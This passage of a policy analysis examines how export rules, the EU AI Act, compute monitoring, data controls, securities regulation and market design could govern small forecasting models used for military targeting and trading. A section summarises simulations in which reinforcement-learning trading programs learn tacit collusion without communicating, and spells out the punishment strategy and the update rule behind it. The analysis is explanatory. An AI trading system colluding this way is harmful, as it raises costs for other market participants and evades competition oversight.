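The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a similar clause for countries under an arms embargo. An exporter needs permission to ship an unlisted item if the authorities say that it is or may be for military use, and an exporter who already knows this must tell them. But the EU's definition of military use is narrower. It covers building an item into military goods, or using it as equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. This would probably include a forecaster built into a weapon, but not one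 that runs on an ordinary laptop and helps an officer decide where to send crews.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says this threshold corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters. The Commission's draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

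The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, broadly the risk of serious, large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

TiRex-2 is too small to meet either threshold. The guidelines also exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. A model that only continues a series of numbers, as TiRex-2 does, seems to fit this exclusion whatever its size.

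Event forecasters come closer to the thresholds because they use language models. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b, the model behind Lightning Rod's strike forecaster, took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the threshold for general-purpose models but below the one for systemic risk. The duties fall on OpenAI because, under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and training on a few thousand questions uses far less.

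Even if the Act covered the forecaster, it would do little to control who uses it, because the basic duties concern documentation and transparency. The Act also excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's attack forecaster, whatever its size. If the supplier sold the same system to an electricity company, the Act would cover that civilian use.

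### What a lower threshold would catch

A training-compute threshold would have to fall to about 5 × 10^20 operations to cover TiRex-2. It would also cover any company that trains a model on two GPUs for a week, such as a shop that forecasts demand, a bank that looks for fraud or a factory that predicts machine faults. These companies would have to calculate their training compute and do paperwork, and regulators would have to find the few dangerous models among all those reported.

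The lower threshold would still miss smaller forecasting models. The SEMPO model has 6.5 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 83 million observations. If each observation counts as a token, one pass through the data takes about 3 × 10^15 operations. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second could do this in under an hour. Even 100 passes would take less than a thousandth of the operations estimated for TiRex-2. A rule that covered this model would also cover models that students train for coursework.

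Regulators could exempt ordinary business uses. The November 2026 chip rule does this for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, because BIS considers them less of a threat. But an exemption works only if the exempt product is hard to use for other purposes. Someone could download a shop's exempt demand forecaster and use it to predict attacks.

### Monitoring computing hardware

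Officials could try to monitor computers instead of models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) recommended research into monitoring the resources that AI needs, including computing hardware. This idea makes sense for the largest models, because training them takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are difficult to hide. The November 2026 rule applies a version of it by requiring data centres to check their customers' identity and ownership.

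Training a small forecasting model on two GPUs would not stand out in a data centre with 10,000, because it would use only 0.02% of them. An inspector would have to examine every job of that size, and even then could not tell from the amount of computing what the model would forecast. The finished model runs on a cheap board with no GPU, so monitoring its use would have to extend to hobbyists and schools.

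Brundage and colleagues also predicted that AI would lower the cost of some attacks and allow more people to carry them out. Small forecasters could contribute to this. They need little computing power, which makes them accessible and also makes hardware monitoring ineffective.

### Military targeting and personal data

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the policy debate relies on compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights because it focuses on biological, nuclear and similar weapons. They warn that compute is a poor guide to ability, since developers can match a large model with less of it, and that a narrow model built for one military task can outperform a general one.

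The paper's greatest concern is personal data. Developers train commercial models on personal information they collect from the web or buy from data brokers, and an enemy could use such a model to identify people and choose targets. As a warning, the paper describes Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. These systems are not foundation models, as the paper acknowledges, so they are better evidence for the danger of using personal data than for the danger of commercial models.

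Khlaaf and colleagues propose that governments keep personal data out of the training of commercial models, and that limits on transferring such data abroad also cover models trained on it. They want armed forces to be able to trace the data and labour behind any AI they use, and to assess whether they can build their own models without commercial ones. They also suggest limits on intelligence agencies' use of personal data bought from brokers. Such purchases can let a government avoid getting a warrant.

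The criticism of thresholds is convincing for small forecasters, as the size calculation shows. A defender could reply that thresholds are meant to select a few very powerful models for closer checks, and may still be useful for this even if they don't prevent targeting. The paper also goes too far in arguing that discussion of publishing weights is futile because attackers can extract a model's parameters and training data through its answers. One study it cites recovered only part of a commercial language model, whereas anyone who downloads open weights gets the whole model.

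Removing personal data from training also makes a language model less useful, because it needs to know about public figures to answer many ordinary questions. It would make little difference to a time-series model, which may have learned mostly from electricity and traffic readings. The danger there comes from the records that users enter later, so restricting the sale of personal data would help more. For example, a user could buy phone location records that show an aid worker's daily routine and enter them into a forecaster that was never trained on personal data.

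### Licences, staged release and conference reviews

Developers can attach conditions to a model's release, such as a ban on military use, but enforcing a ban is difficult. Meta's licence for its Llama models included such a ban, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military intelligence work. Meta could say that the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. It allowed US defence agencies to use Llama the same month.

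A licence that banned some uses would mainly affect companies that care about being sued, including defence contractors in the developer's own country. Google and Amazon have released TimesFM and Chronos under a licence that allows any use, and stricter terms for a new version would not apply to the old ones. If a licence restricted who could receive copies, the model might no longer count as published, and US export rules could apply to it again.

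In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version first and watches for misuse before publishing a stronger one, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. This works poorly for small forecasters because the weakest version may already be good enough. Chronos-2-small scored within about two points of the best model on the Raspberry Pi. The developer would also detect little of the misuse, because it has no record of offline use.

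Keeping the model on the developer's servers is more promising for event forecasters. Lightning Rod, for example, could restrict its strike forecaster to vetted customers and monitor their questions for suspicious patterns. This resembles the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues suggested exploring. These measures would limit misuse of that service, but a student can now train a smaller event forecaster for a few hundred dollars at most.

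Brundage and colleagues also suggested assessing risks before publishing research in areas of special concern. A conference could ask researchers for such an assessment when they submit forecasting papers, but many post their papers and models online before the review. Reviewers also have no particular reason to object to a model if they see only tests on electricity data. Closely checking papers that come with sensitive data, such as records of attacks or aid convoys, would be more useful. There are probably few of these, so the checks would take little work, and withholding the data could prevent harm even if the model were public.

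### Control of sensitive data

Forecasting drone attacks requires recent records of them, which are much harder to get than a forecasting model. Ukraine already shares its software more freely than its combat data, as Germany will get the DELTA software but not the data. Data controls can also be more precise than model controls, because a government can restrict data on the locations of air-defence crews without affecting anyone who forecasts electricity demand.

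Governments can restrict access to data partly under existing law. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that US export rules cover some technical data with military uses, and that a 2024 executive order restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain countries. They suggest explicit restrictions on data that supports intelligence, surveillance or command systems.

Restricting access to data fails where the data are public. Lightning Rod trained its strike forecaster on news, and a government can't keep news from an enemy without censoring it for everyone. Broad restrictions could also harm aid agencies, so a rule should delay or blur only the most dangerous details, such as a convoy's exact departure times.

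### Testing duties and international commitments

An army knows which forecasting models it uses even when outsiders don't, so its government can require tests before buying or using any model, whatever its size or origin. A useful test would compare the model with a naive forecast, check its calibration for each area and repeat both checks after the enemy changes tactics. Ukraine's defence ministry has not published results of such tests for Model No. 13. The army could also log each forecast with the decision that followed, so investigators could later see whether an officer had relied on a bad forecast.

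Publishing everything would help the enemy, but a parliamentary committee or an independent military inspector could see the results in secret. The main weakness of these duties is that governments would supervise themselves, and some would do it badly.

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. It is less clear whether this duty covers a forecasting model that only advises an officer.

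A political declaration on military AI that the US launched in 2023 covers this kind of software more clearly, because it includes systems that support decisions. It calls for rigorous testing and for training the people who use them. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

A newer set of commitments drew less support. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles on topics such as human responsibility and testing. The US and China declined. These commitments are voluntary too, and no inspectors check whether a state has tested its forecasting models. Armed groups have not signed any of them and can download the same models.

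## Trading rules and market surveillance

Unlike a commander's decision, a trade leaves a record with a broker or exchange, so regulators can police trading without knowing which model, if any, produced it. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed regulating prediction methods more directly when firms use them on customers, but it withdrew the proposal two years later.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

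The SEC voted three to two in July 2023 to propose the rule (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*), because it was worried about conflicts of interest. A trading app, for example, can predict which customers will respond to an alert by trading more. If the alerts produce 500,000 extra trades a year, and the broker earns 50 cents on each while the customer loses an average of a dollar, the broker gains $250,000 and customers lose $500,000. The model here forecasts customers' behaviour instead of share prices, and more accurate forecasts do customers more harm.

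The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) covered any model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". It would have applied only to brokers and investment advisers who used such a method in dealing with investors. Someone trading their own money with a downloaded model would have had no new duties.

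A firm would have had to examine every current or reasonably foreseeable use of such a method and decide whether that use put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. If so, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. It would also have needed written procedures, a yearly review and records of these steps. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough, because the SEC expected disclosures about complex, changing models to be long, technical and hard to understand.

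The definition was broad enough to cover both a neural network that predicts share returns and a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend how to divide savings between types of investment. It did not cover a web page showing an account balance or a chatbot that resets passwords.

One objection, in a legal commentary on Mondaq, was that the definitions could capture almost every communication with a customer. The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers*, contrasted the plan with the usual disclosure-centred approach and said the plan would require extensive testing. The broker Robinhood had told the SEC in 2021 that investors can deal with conflicts of interest if firms disclose them adequately.

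The objection about breadth is strong, since a small adviser with a spreadsheet would have had to do much of the same paperwork as a large trading app. The defence of disclosure is weaker, because an alert can prompt a trade within seconds and hardly anyone rereads a broker's terms first. The SEC's own example was its 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab, which had advertised automated portfolios with no fee. The company allegedly kept part of each portfolio in cash because this guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. The SEC could act under existing law because Schwab allegedly hid this conflict of interest. If Schwab had disclosed it in the small print, the case would have been harder to bring.

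In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* describes the withdrawals as part of undoing the Biden administration's agenda, so the proposal's withdrawal is poor evidence that the objections to it were right. The SEC would need to issue a new proposal for any future action, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

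A new proposal would face the same difficulty in defining which methods it covers. A definition that includes every forecasting method would include spreadsheets, but under one limited to neural networks, a firm could choose whom to alert with an older statistical method and do nearly the same harm. A rule against prompts that enrich a broker at customers' expense would avoid the problem, because it would apply whatever method the broker used. Regulators would then have to prove the harm, which is harder than proving that a firm used a model.

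### Rules on what traders do

Most trading law already concerns conduct. Insider-dealing law depends on what traders knew and what duties they had, and manipulation law depends on how their orders mislead others. In spoofing, one form of manipulation, a trader places large sell orders to push the price down, buys at the lower price, then cancels the sell orders. US futures law bans orders placed with the intent to cancel them, and intent is hard to establish if a program learned to spoof by itself. In the EU, orders that give a false signal about supply or price can count as manipulation even if regulators can't prove intent.

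The EU also imposes special duties on algorithmic trading, which Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes as trading in which a computer automatically sets details of an order. Trading with TiRex-2 on a Raspberry Pi counts as algorithmic trading if the Pi sets the size or timing of the order, but not if it only displays a forecast and its owner decides what to buy.

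Investment firms that trade with algorithms must test them, limit the size and price of orders, monitor trading as it happens and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The rules don't mention AI, but the law firm Macfarlanes reports that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms to consider it in their annual self-assessments. ESMA (2026) set out this expectation in a non-binding briefing published in February.

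In the US, brokers must check orders, including those from customers, before they reach an exchange. These checks can prevent losses like Knight Capital's in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was not a forecasting model, and a limit on total orders would have cut off the orders without anyone having to understand the fault.

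### From a suspicious order to an investigation

Suppose a US retailer is about to accept a takeover bid. On Tuesday, a customer of an online broker buys 2,000 of the retailer's shares at $50. The broker's software confirms that the customer has the money and forwards the order. Each firm that handles the order reports its time, price, size and an account identifier to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and options. On Thursday the bid becomes public, the price rises to $65, and the customer has made $30,000.

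FINRA, which regulates US brokers, searches for unusual purchases made before announcements like this. The customer's purchases have averaged $4,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000. A purchase of $100,000 is 32 standard deviations above the average, so FINRA's program raises an alert.

An analyst then checks whether a newspaper had already reported the bid and whether other accounts bought at the same time. FINRA asks the companies for the names of people who knew about the bid and checks whether any of them are linked to the account holder through relatives, colleagues or old addresses. The broker knows the account holder's name, but the audit trail may not include it, because in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individuals' names. If FINRA finds a connection, it passes the case to the SEC, which can demand phone and bank records.

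A customer who places an order just before a takeover bid is announced may have a brother who works for the bidder's lawyers, or may have run a model that predicts takeovers from public filings, which is lawful. The order looks the same in both cases. The SEC can demand the customer's computer, but the customer may have deleted the model's log.

A guilty customer could also produce a forecast after the trade as an excuse. If each version of a model has a 5% chance of recommending these shares by luck, someone who tries 50 independent versions has a 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, chance of finding at least one that does. A forecast produced after the trade is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Dated forecasts from before the trade are much better evidence, especially if the customer also kept the unsuccessful ones and traded on them.

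In the EU, firms' transaction reports include an ID for any algorithm that made the investment decision. Supervisors can use the ID to find other trades by the same program, but the firm assigns it, and it contains no information about how the program works. In 2015 the CFTC proposed to let officials inspect algorithmic traders' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would endanger their most valuable secrets, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. Access to source code would have been of limited use for neural networks, because officials can't read the reason for a trade from a network's code and weights.

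Regulators are also using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026). This could help them read messages between a suspect and an insider, but it could not recover a deleted log.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs may also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates markets in which trading programs learn by trial and error and cannot communicate. In the main version, two programs receive an asset's true value before everyone else.

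In a simplified example of what they could gain, an asset normally costs 100, but programs A and B have information showing that it is now worth 112. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1, and they pay the final price for every unit.

| Units bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 and 3 | 107 | 20 | 15 |

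Both programs earn more when each buys 3 than when each buys 4, but either can earn still more by buying 4 while the other buys 3. Now suppose that whenever the price reaches 107, both buy 4 for the next two rounds. A program that buys 4 while the other buys 3 gains 2 once, then loses 2 in each of those two rounds. If each round's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous round's, as in the simulations, the losses are worth 2 × (0.95 + 0.95²), or about 3.7, which is more than the gain of 2, so the program does better by continuing to buy 3.

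Programs in the simulations learned a strategy like this when there was little random trading to obscure the price. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. After a trade, it updated one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

When random trading was heavy, the programs reached a similar result by learning badly. A large order loses a lot of money if other traders happen to buy at the same moment, so the program lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and rarely tries one again. If a large order happens to do well, the program repeats it until the estimate falls back to a realistic level. Only the underestimates persist, so both programs settle on small orders. Dou and colleagues call the first result collusion through "artificial intelligence" and this one collusion through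 "artificial stupidity".

Average profits stayed between the competitive level and that of a perfect cartel at every level of random trading tested. More collusion also made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that there was none according to the Wharton paper. This is a fair point about the word "collusion" and about blame, but in the example, whoever sells at 106 instead of 108 loses the same amount with or without an agreement. Competition law gives little help because investigators look for communication or shared intent.

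Nobody has shown this happening in a real financial market. Goldstein (2026) says in slides for a European Central Bank conference that suitable data are not readily available. The simulated programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable behavior, which would take between three and 8,500 years at one round per second of US trading hours. Firms can train programs faster in simulated markets, but a program trained against simulated rivals may not cooperate with real ones.

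A forecasting model such as TiRex-2 could not collude by itself, because it predicts numbers and doesn't learn from trading profits. Cheap forecasts might even make collusion less likely. Dou and colleagues found less collusion when more traders were informed, and a free model could inform more traders if it forecast prices well.

### Many traders with one model

Sharing a model creates a different risk, which is that its users all buy or sell together. Suppose *n* traders each buy or sell $1 million, with either choice equally likely, and *r* is the correlation between any two traders' choices. The typical size of their combined order, in millions of dollars, is

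√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 traders who choose independently, this is $10 million, because most of their orders cancel out. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is $33 million. If all 100 follow the same forecast, it is $100 million.

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that widespread use of a few open or commercial models could produce correlated positions and make a sell-off worse. In April 2026 the Bank said it was testing herding by AI agents in simulations (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It repeated the warning in November (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

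Herding predates these models. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares. So far, evidence that AI makes herding worse is lacking. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds using AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds. This is better evidence than a simulation because it comes from real funds, but it isn't conclusive, since funds that build their own models may behave differently from thousands of people who download the same one.

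Users of the same model will often get different forecasts, because they give it different data and forecast over different periods. Hobbyists who enter the same public prices with the standard settings will probably get the most similar forecasts, but most have little money to trade. Large firms that buy the same commercial system are a greater concern, though few let AI trade alone for now. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 86% of firms used AI but autonomous trading remained limited.

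A firm's own shut-off switch may not stop herding, because every program could be working as its owner intended. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that the Bank was exploring market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). For most of the trading day, US share trading already stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%. Such a pause works whatever models traders use, but it also stops people who urgently need to sell, and some may rush to sell before it begins.

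### Making an advantage less valuable

Regulators could also reduce what traders earn from being first. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at one price. Suppose bad news cuts a share's value from $100 to $99 while someone's offer to buy at $100 is still open. In ordinary trading, the fastest firm sells to that buyer at $100. In an auction, the buyer has a moment to cancel, and if the offer remains, competing sellers push the price down to about $99.

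A lead of 5 microseconds, typical in the London races, would then matter only if the auction closed during those 5 microseconds. With auctions every tenth of a second, this would happen in about one race in 20,000. With auctions every second, even a Raspberry Pi that takes 120 milliseconds per forecast would miss the next auction only about 12% of the time, ignoring network delays.

Aquilina and colleagues' 17% saving in trading costs is an estimate, not a trial result. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions that last up to a tenth of a second, but ordinary trading continues alongside them, so the races continue too. Taiwan's stock exchange used auctions every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide at the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison of trading costs is unreliable.

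For most investors, the direct drawback of auctions would be a very short wait. Exchanges would be harder to persuade because they earn money from renting space to fast traders, and an exchange that switched alone could lose business to its rivals. A trial on randomly chosen shares, with every exchange taking part, would be a sensible next step. Auctions would not reduce advantages that last for days, such as those gained from satellite counts of parked cars.

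Rules on access to data can address some of those longer advantages. Since 2000, US companies have had to make important information public when they give it to selected analysts or investors. Extending this duty to satellite companies would remove much of their reason to collect the data. Letting them delay publication by several weeks would protect their business but leave most of the trading advantage in place.

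Equal access is easier to justify when the public has already paid for the data. Until 2018, the US Department of Agriculture gave journalists its crop reports shortly before publication so they could prepare stories, and some traders received the figures through news services seconds before the public could download them. The department now releases the reports to everyone at the same time. This change took away the journalists' preparation time but did not require the department to inspect anyone's forecasting model.
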